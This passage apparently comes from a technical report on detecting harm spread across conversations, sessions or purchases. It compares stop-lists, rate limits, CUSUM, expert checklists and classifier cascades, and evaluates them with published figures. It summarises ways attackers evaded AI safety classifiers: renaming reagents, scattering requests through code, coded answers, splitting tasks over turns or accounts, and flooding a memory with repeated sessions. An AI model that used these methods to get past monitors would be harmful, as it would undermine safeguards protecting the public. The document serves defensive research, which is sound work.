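To find harm that is spread over weeks, a provider has to keep weeks of conversations. At a million conversations a day, a 30-day history holds 30 million, of which 3,000 are harmful in the example above. The other 99.99% belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and a leak or a curious employee could expose them. False alarms also reduce privacy, since reviewers would read about 28,000 harmless conversations a day to find 92 harmful ones.

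Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing (*data minimisation*). It also allows an organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires (*storage limitation*). The article doesn't specify a number of days, so a provider has to justify how long it keeps histories. Possible future usefulness is a weak justification if a shorter history would catch nearly as many attacks.

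A provider can keep less data by storing risk scores, a checklist of capabilities or a few selected messages instead of full conversations. But a score attached to an account is still personal data. A stored set of someone's most suspicious messages may be more revealing than a random sample, because it is likely to include their questions about drugs, illness or violence. Discarding the full conversations also makes it harder for a reviewer to check an alarm, or for a user to contest one.

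Longer memory can also make detection worse. Canale's risk scores faded over time, and when their half-life rose from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. But if a provider deletes everything after 30 days and someone waits two months between the first and last pieces of a plan, the provider never has all the pieces at once to judge.

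## How far do stop-lists and other cheap rules get?

A detector that reads whole histories needs labelled groups, computing power and stored data. A pharmacy's computer needs almost none of these to warn about two medicines that are dangerous together, because somebody has already listed the pair. Simple rules like this range from lists of banned words to checklists that a language model fills in. Most catch only one or two of the four kinds of group harm: a hidden harmful item, an accumulation of weak signs, a harmful combination and a harmful order.

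### Lists of words and items

A *stop-list* of single words or items is the easiest rule to run. Moderators can maintain it by hand, and checking an item against it takes almost no time. It can catch a hidden harmful item, such as the knife in the suitcase, if the item has a recognisable name. It fails when people change the name. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a chatbot to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" in its answers, which a list of reagent names would have missed.

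Word lists are bad at detecting joint harm, even when nobody disguises their requests. Suppose 2,000 customers a month ask a pharmacy for medicine A and 3,000 ask for medicine B. The medicines are dangerous only together, and four customers ask for both. The table shows what different lists would do.

| Entries on the list | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 | 0 |
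| A | 4 of 4 | 1,996 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 2,996 |
| A and B, separately | 4 of 4 | 4,992 |
| The pair "A with B" | 4 of 4 | 0 |

A stop-list of single items can't record that two medicines are dangerous only together, so it must either ban a useful medicine or miss the dangerous combination. More reports of poisoned patients wouldn't fix this.

### Lists of combinations

A list of forbidden pairs solves this problem. It can also handle order, for example by including "reads credentials, then sends an email" but not the reverse.

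Someone has to find the combinations that belong on a stop-list, and a catalogue of 1,000 products contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. An expert who judged one combination a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about four years for the pairs and nearly 1,400 years for the triples. Adding one product to the catalogue creates another 1,000 pairs and 499,500 triples. Checking a basket against a finished list is much easier, since ten products form only 45 pairs and 120 triples.

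A combination list is therefore enough when the harmful combinations are few and already known to experts, the items have stable names, and the catalogue is closed. Pharmacies come close to meeting these conditions, because every medicine has a registered name and researchers study interactions. An agent with 20 fixed tools may also qualify, because a security engineer could review all 190 pairs of tools in an afternoon.

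The list stops working if one of those tools can run any command the agent writes, because the tool's name then doesn't show whether the agent is reading a file or sending one. Conversations are even harder, because almost every message is new and users can rephrase it. Listing pairs of categories, such as "reads confidential data" with "sends something out", covers more cases, but something then has to assign each action to a category. A list also doesn't record purpose, so it can't separate hobbyists who buy a pair of chemicals from bombers who buy the same pair.

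### Flagging the group if any item is flagged

A system can run a classifier on each item instead of matching names, and flag the whole group if the classifier flags any item. This catches hidden harmful items even when the wording is new. A machine-learning team maintains the system by retraining the classifier on new attacks. Like the maximum rule, it misses harm that comes only from the combination of items, and false alarms are more likely in longer conversations.

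*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with scoring the whole conversation as one text. Its detector, BAGEL, averages the scores of up to nine small classifiers, each trained on a different collection of single prompts. The paper tests both methods on 2,400 conversations, using BAGEL and two existing moderation models. The table also gives *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations passed. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

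| Detector | Input | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, nine classifiers | Each turn | 82.0% | 59.7% | 0.61 |
| BAGEL, nine classifiers | Whole conversation | 84.5% | 50.8% | 0.67 |
| BAGEL, five classifiers | Each turn | 94.6% | 89.4% | 0.53 |
| BAGEL, five classifiers | Whole conversation | 89.4% | 74.8% | 0.57 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Each turn | 29.1% | 23.9% | 0.53 |
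| OpenAI's moderation service | Whole conversation | 11.4% | 6.2% | 0.53 |
| ShieldGemma | Each turn | 22.5% | 19.6% | 0.51 |
| ShieldGemma | Whole conversation | 16.5% | 10.0% | 0.53 |

By balanced accuracy, every detector did at least as well judging whole conversations as judging turn by turn, though most of the results are close to guessing. By F1, BAGEL did better with whole conversations and the two moderation models did better turn by turn. F1 is misleading here because the published scores imply that about 48% of the conversations were harmful, so a detector that flagged every conversation would have an F1 score of about 0.65. BAGEL with five classifiers scored 0.648 when it judged each turn.

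The comparison was somewhat unfair to whole conversations, because BAGEL can read only 512 tokens and Hassan and colleagues cut off the rest. They also didn't train BAGEL on any conversations. So their results show how well a single-prompt detector works on conversations, not how well a detector trained on conversations would do.

### Counts and rate limits

A counting rule flags a group when it contains too many items of one type within a set period. It works for harm that accumulates, such as the forty silent phone calls, and needs only a counter for each account. The operations team chooses the limit and the period. The rule can't detect harm that comes from a combination of actions, because ten harmless actions produce a higher count than the two that together leak the data.

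People who know the limit can stay below it or use more accounts. The copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. A lifetime limit low enough to stop the average account in those campaigns would also stop many busy customers.

US law applies a counting rule to cash. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer could otherwise avoid a report by making several smaller ones. Under *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, several transactions count as one if the bank "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Cash in and cash out have separate totals. The table shows how this works when the bank recognises the customer.

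| Transactions | Total | Report required? |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 paid in at each of three branches on Tuesday | $12,000 in | Yes |
| $6,000 paid in on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday | $12,000 in, all counted on Monday | Yes |
| $6,000 paid in and $6,000 taken out on Tuesday | $6,000 each way | No |
| $9,000 paid in on Tuesday and $9,000 on Wednesday | $9,000 each day | No |

Including every branch prevents the simplest kind of splitting. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from US banking regulators, repeats this requirement. The rule still depends on a linking key. If four people deposit money for a fifth and the bank doesn't know they are connected, it has no combined total to report.

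The daily total also misses the two deposits of $9,000, because they fall on different days. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) addresses this by prohibiting people from structuring transactions to evade the report. A chatbot provider could similarly forbid users from spreading one task over several accounts. But somebody would still have to notice the pattern and establish its purpose, which a daily total can't do.

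The wording of these regulations doesn't show how much crime the reports uncover. The number of reports doesn't measure success either, because a restaurant that banks a busy weekend's takings can exceed the limit as easily as a drug dealer.

### Adding up suspicion with CUSUM

A count gives every item the same weight. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, gives more weight to more suspicious items. After each item it updates a running total:

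Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k), starting from G₀ = 0.

Here sₜ is the item's suspicion score, and k is an allowance set between the usual scores of harmless items and those of an attack. The system raises an alarm when G reaches a limit h. The table shows a conversation with k = 0.3 and h = 1.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score sₜ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
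| Total Gₜ | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The alarm comes at turn 7. A rule that flagged only single scores above 0.8 would have missed this conversation. The total can't fall below zero, so a harmless opening can't offset the suspicious messages that follow. Without this floor, 20 turns scoring 0.1 each would bring the total down to −4, and an attacker could then send many suspicious messages before it returned to zero.

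CUSUM is popular because it detects a change quickly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which studies how soon a monitor can detect that a language model has started making things up, cites a lower bound on any detector's delay. CUSUM approaches that bound in the limit. This guarantee holds only if the scores average below k before the attack and above k once it starts.

Joint harm can violate this requirement. If every turn scores 0.2, the total in the example stays at zero however long the conversation lasts. Harmless turns can also dilute a suspicious one. After a turn that scores 0.6, two harmless turns that score 0.1 each bring the total back to zero.

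Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested CUSUM on 6,000 conversations, using attacks that spread a harmful aim over four polite turns. The attack succeeded in 2,526 conversations, and CUSUM raised an alarm in 306 of them, a recall of 12.1%. It also raised an alarm in 523 of the other 3,474 (15.1%), so alarms were no more common when the attack succeeded than when it didn't. Many of the other conversations seem to have been failed attacks, so 15.1% isn't necessarily the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

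The same total can work much better when each turn's score takes the earlier turns into account. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes each score from the activations of a language model that has read the conversation so far. A question about which street is quietest in the evening can then score higher if the user has already asked about a former partner's working hours. On three collections of multi-turn attacks, SafeDream's AUC was 0.91 to 0.92 and its false-positive rate 7 to 8%. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82.

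SafeDream's alarms came on average 1.1 to 1.2 turns before the chatbot complied. When CUSUM's total is high but still below the limit, SafeDream also simulates how the conversation might continue. Yan and colleagues found that this simulation contributed most to early detection, while CUSUM mainly reduced false alarms. The two studies used different attacks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. Still, adding up scores can't recover a connection between turns that the scores don't reflect. A team that uses CUSUM for joint harm therefore has to maintain a scorer that reads the history, which takes much more work than maintaining the rule alone.

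### Checklists for sellers

A checklist keeps different warning signs separate instead of adding them into one total. The European Union uses one for *explosives precursors*, chemicals that have ordinary uses but can also go into home-made explosives. The European Commission lists the 2017 Parsons Green bombing on the London Underground among the terrorist attacks that used home-made explosives.

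The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) starts with two lists of chemicals. The public may not buy those on one list above certain concentrations, except under a national licence within set limits. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases of chemicals on either list within 24 hours of judging them suspicious. They have to consider all the circumstances, and in particular whether the customer:

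- is unclear about the intended use
- is unfamiliar with the intended use or can't plausibly explain it
- wants "quantities, combinations or concentrations uncommon for legitimate use"
- refuses to prove their identity, address or professional status
- insists on an unusual way of paying, such as a large amount of cash

This checklist covers combinations, accumulation and some evidence of purpose. A shop assistant can ask a customer what the chemicals are for, but a program that scans listings can't. The checklist sets no fixed score, so its accuracy depends on the shop assistant's judgement or the website's procedures.

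Both lists need updating because criminals can quickly change the substances they use, as the European Union notes in the regulation's preamble. The Commission can add chemicals to the reporting list, urgently if necessary, and national governments can impose their own restrictions. Until they do, the duty to report does not cover a dangerous combination of unlisted chemicals. Splitting purchases is also a problem, since someone who buys one chemical from each of two shops may look ordinary in both.

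The evidence that the checklist works is weak. The preamble says the previous regulation, from 2013, helped reduce the threat, but that existing controls had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". The current regulation requires governments to report the number of suspicious transactions every year. That number isn't enough to calculate precision or recall, because it doesn't show how many of the reported buyers were planning an attack and leaves out the purchases that nobody reported. The regulation required the Commission to evaluate it by 2 February 2026, and an evaluation would need both kinds of information to measure how well the checklist detects bombers.

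### A checklist filled in by a language model

Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, applies a checklist to a user's sessions with an AI agent. Experts list the capabilities each type of attack requires. For a phishing attack, these might include a copied login page and an email that leads the victim to it. A language model then reads the assistant's outputs from each session and ticks the capabilities they demonstrate. The model doesn't read the user's messages, so a false explanation such as "I'm moving my website" has less influence.

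Write vⱼ for the list of ticks from session j, with 1 for each demonstrated capability and 0 for the rest. Magnet combines the sessions by

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₘ.

Once Magnet ticks a capability in any session, it stays ticked. Magnet flags the user when V contains at least a chosen share of the capabilities listed for any one attack. In multiple-instance learning, this is the presence-based assumption, or its "r out of k" version. Experts write the types, so Magnet doesn't need labelled groups to learn which combination is harmful. It ignores order, but order rarely matters for an attacker who is collecting components.

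Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other, a ranked memory, kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the capabilities and had a language model read them together. The test was balanced, and if exactly half the scenarios were harmful, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 168 | Harmless scenarios flagged, of 168 | F1 |
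|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 75 | 3 | 61.0% |
| Ranked memory | 121 | 7 | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 84.0% |

Combining sessions made a large difference, since Magnet and the ranked memory each caught at least 46 more attacks than the single-session judge. Magnet caught only five more than the ranked memory, which could be chance.

A second test gave a clearer reason to prefer the checklist. An attacker can repeat one suspicious message until the copies push everything else out of the memory. Isak and Dressman simulated this on a sample of 100 attacks by repeating the messages of one session in each.

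| Copies of the session | Recall, ranked memory | Recall, Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The memory's recall dropped sharply at 20 copies, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%. Repeating a session can't remove a tick, so Magnet's variation probably comes from the language model that fills in the checklist. The memory did better than Magnet at 15 copies, which suggests differences of several points in this table mean little. Adding harmless sessions instead of copies had little effect on any of the three detectors.

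Permanent ticks make long-term users more likely to be flagged for harmless use. Suppose an attack's list has five capabilities, Magnet flags anyone with at least three of them, and each capability has an independent 0.5% chance of being ticked in a harmless session. After 200 harmless sessions, each capability has a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of being ticked, and the chance of at least three ticks is about 74%. A provider could let ticks expire, but an attacker could then wait for the early ones to expire.

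The tests of Magnet covered only phishing and incendiary devices, and assumed that each attacker used a single user ID. Most importantly, Magnet can detect only attacks whose components experts have listed in advance. The test attacks followed such lists, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker finds a different route to the same harm.

### Comparing rules with learned group models

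Magnet and the two methods it was compared with all use a language model, so the comparison doesn't show how well a plain list would have done. Pratap and colleagues used keywords to score half of their conversations, but combined the results with those of a language-model scorer.

In Pinjari and Saint-Germain's experiment with attacked agents, DriftNet caught far more attacks than a classifier that counted outside recipients and suspicious words. But that classifier learned how to use its counts from labelled runs, so it wasn't a hand-written stop-list.

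A fair test would run a combination list, a checklist and a learned model on the same groups, and report results separately for combinations the list's writers knew about and those they didn't. The list should do very well on the known combinations and catch the others only by accident. The test should also include a simple learned baseline such as mean pooling, which did well on Hu and colleagues' conversations.

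### Cascades

A cheap rule can also select what goes to a model that costs more to run, an arrangement called a *cascade*. One example from real traffic is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older version judged the user's prompt and the chatbot's answer separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question through computer code, or by having the chatbot give a coded answer that made sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, and then cut the cost of running it.

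In the final system, a *linear probe* checks every exchange by computing a weighted sum of the chatbot's activations. The chatbot has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares the versions. A serious breach is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

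| System | Computing cost (older version = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious breaches found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer judged separately | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

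Judging the prompt and answer together halved the rate of serious breaches, as one would expect if some attacks are harmful only in combination. But there were so few breaches that the difference could be due to chance.

The compute savings are much clearer. In the version with two language models, the smaller one needed a third as much compute as the larger one on the same input and passed on about 10% of traffic. The larger model therefore used about 0.3 units of compute for every unit the smaller one used, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. Replacing the smaller model with a probe removed most of that compute. The final system uses less than 1/40 of the compute of the classifier that read every exchange in full, although newer models and better engineering account for part of the reduction.

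Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the language model, and the refusal rate was 0.05%. In a million exchanges, the language model would read 55,000 and 500 would be refused. The refusal rate counts both correct refusals and false alarms, so it doesn't measure the system's precision.

The second stage of a cascade can't recover what the first stage discards. If the first stage passes on a share R₁ of harmful groups and the second catches a share R₂ of those, the recall is R₁ × R₂. Suppose a first stage that judges single items passes on 95% of groups with a hidden harmful item, and the second stage catches 90% of those. Recall for these groups is then 86%. But if the first stage can't distinguish groups with joint harm from other traffic, it passes on only 5.5% of them, the same share as for the rest. Recall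 for groups with joint harm then can't exceed 5.5%, even if the second stage is perfect.

The probe avoids part of this problem because the chatbot's activations depend on the whole conversation so far, but it can't connect separate sessions or accounts. For harm spread over sessions, the first stage has to be a rule that applies to whole groups, such as a checklist or the clusters of similar requests that Brown and colleagues used. A provider can estimate what the first stage misses by also sending a random sample of the discarded groups to the second stage. The sample has to be large when harm is rare. If one discarded group in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains only one harmful group on average.

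### Rules and learned models side by side

The table compares the rules with the main kinds of learned model. "Labels" means examples for training, and every method also needs labelled cases for testing.

| Method | Harm it can catch | Labels needed | Computing cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word or item list | Hidden item | None | Almost none | Misses new names and all combinations of allowed items |
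| Combination list | Known combinations, in a particular order if necessary | None, but experts must supply the entries | Very low | Misses unlisted combinations and renamed items |
| Any item flagged | Hidden item | Items | One small model call per item | Misses joint harm, and false alarms grow with length |
| Count or rate limit | Accumulation | None | One counter per account | Fails when people split activity over accounts or time |
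| CUSUM | Accumulation, and other kinds if the scorer reads the history | Items or turns | One score per item | Stays silent if every score looks harmless |
| Expert checklist | Known combinations, even across sessions | None, but experts must list the parts | About one language-model call per session | Misses unlisted harms and collects false ticks over time |
| Mean pooling with a linear classifier | Accumulation and some hidden items | Groups | Low | Can't represent combinations and dilutes single items |
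| Trained set model | Hidden item, accumulation and combination | Many groups, with hard negatives | Low to moderate | Ignores order and may miss new combinations |
| Trained sequence model | All four kinds | Many groups, with hard negatives | Moderate | May learn shortcuts or lose early items |
| Language model that reads the whole group | All four kinds, in principle | None or few | High | Sensitive to length, dilution and the order of evidence |
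| Cascade | Only what both stages catch | Depends on the stages | Low on average | Loses whatever the first stage misses |
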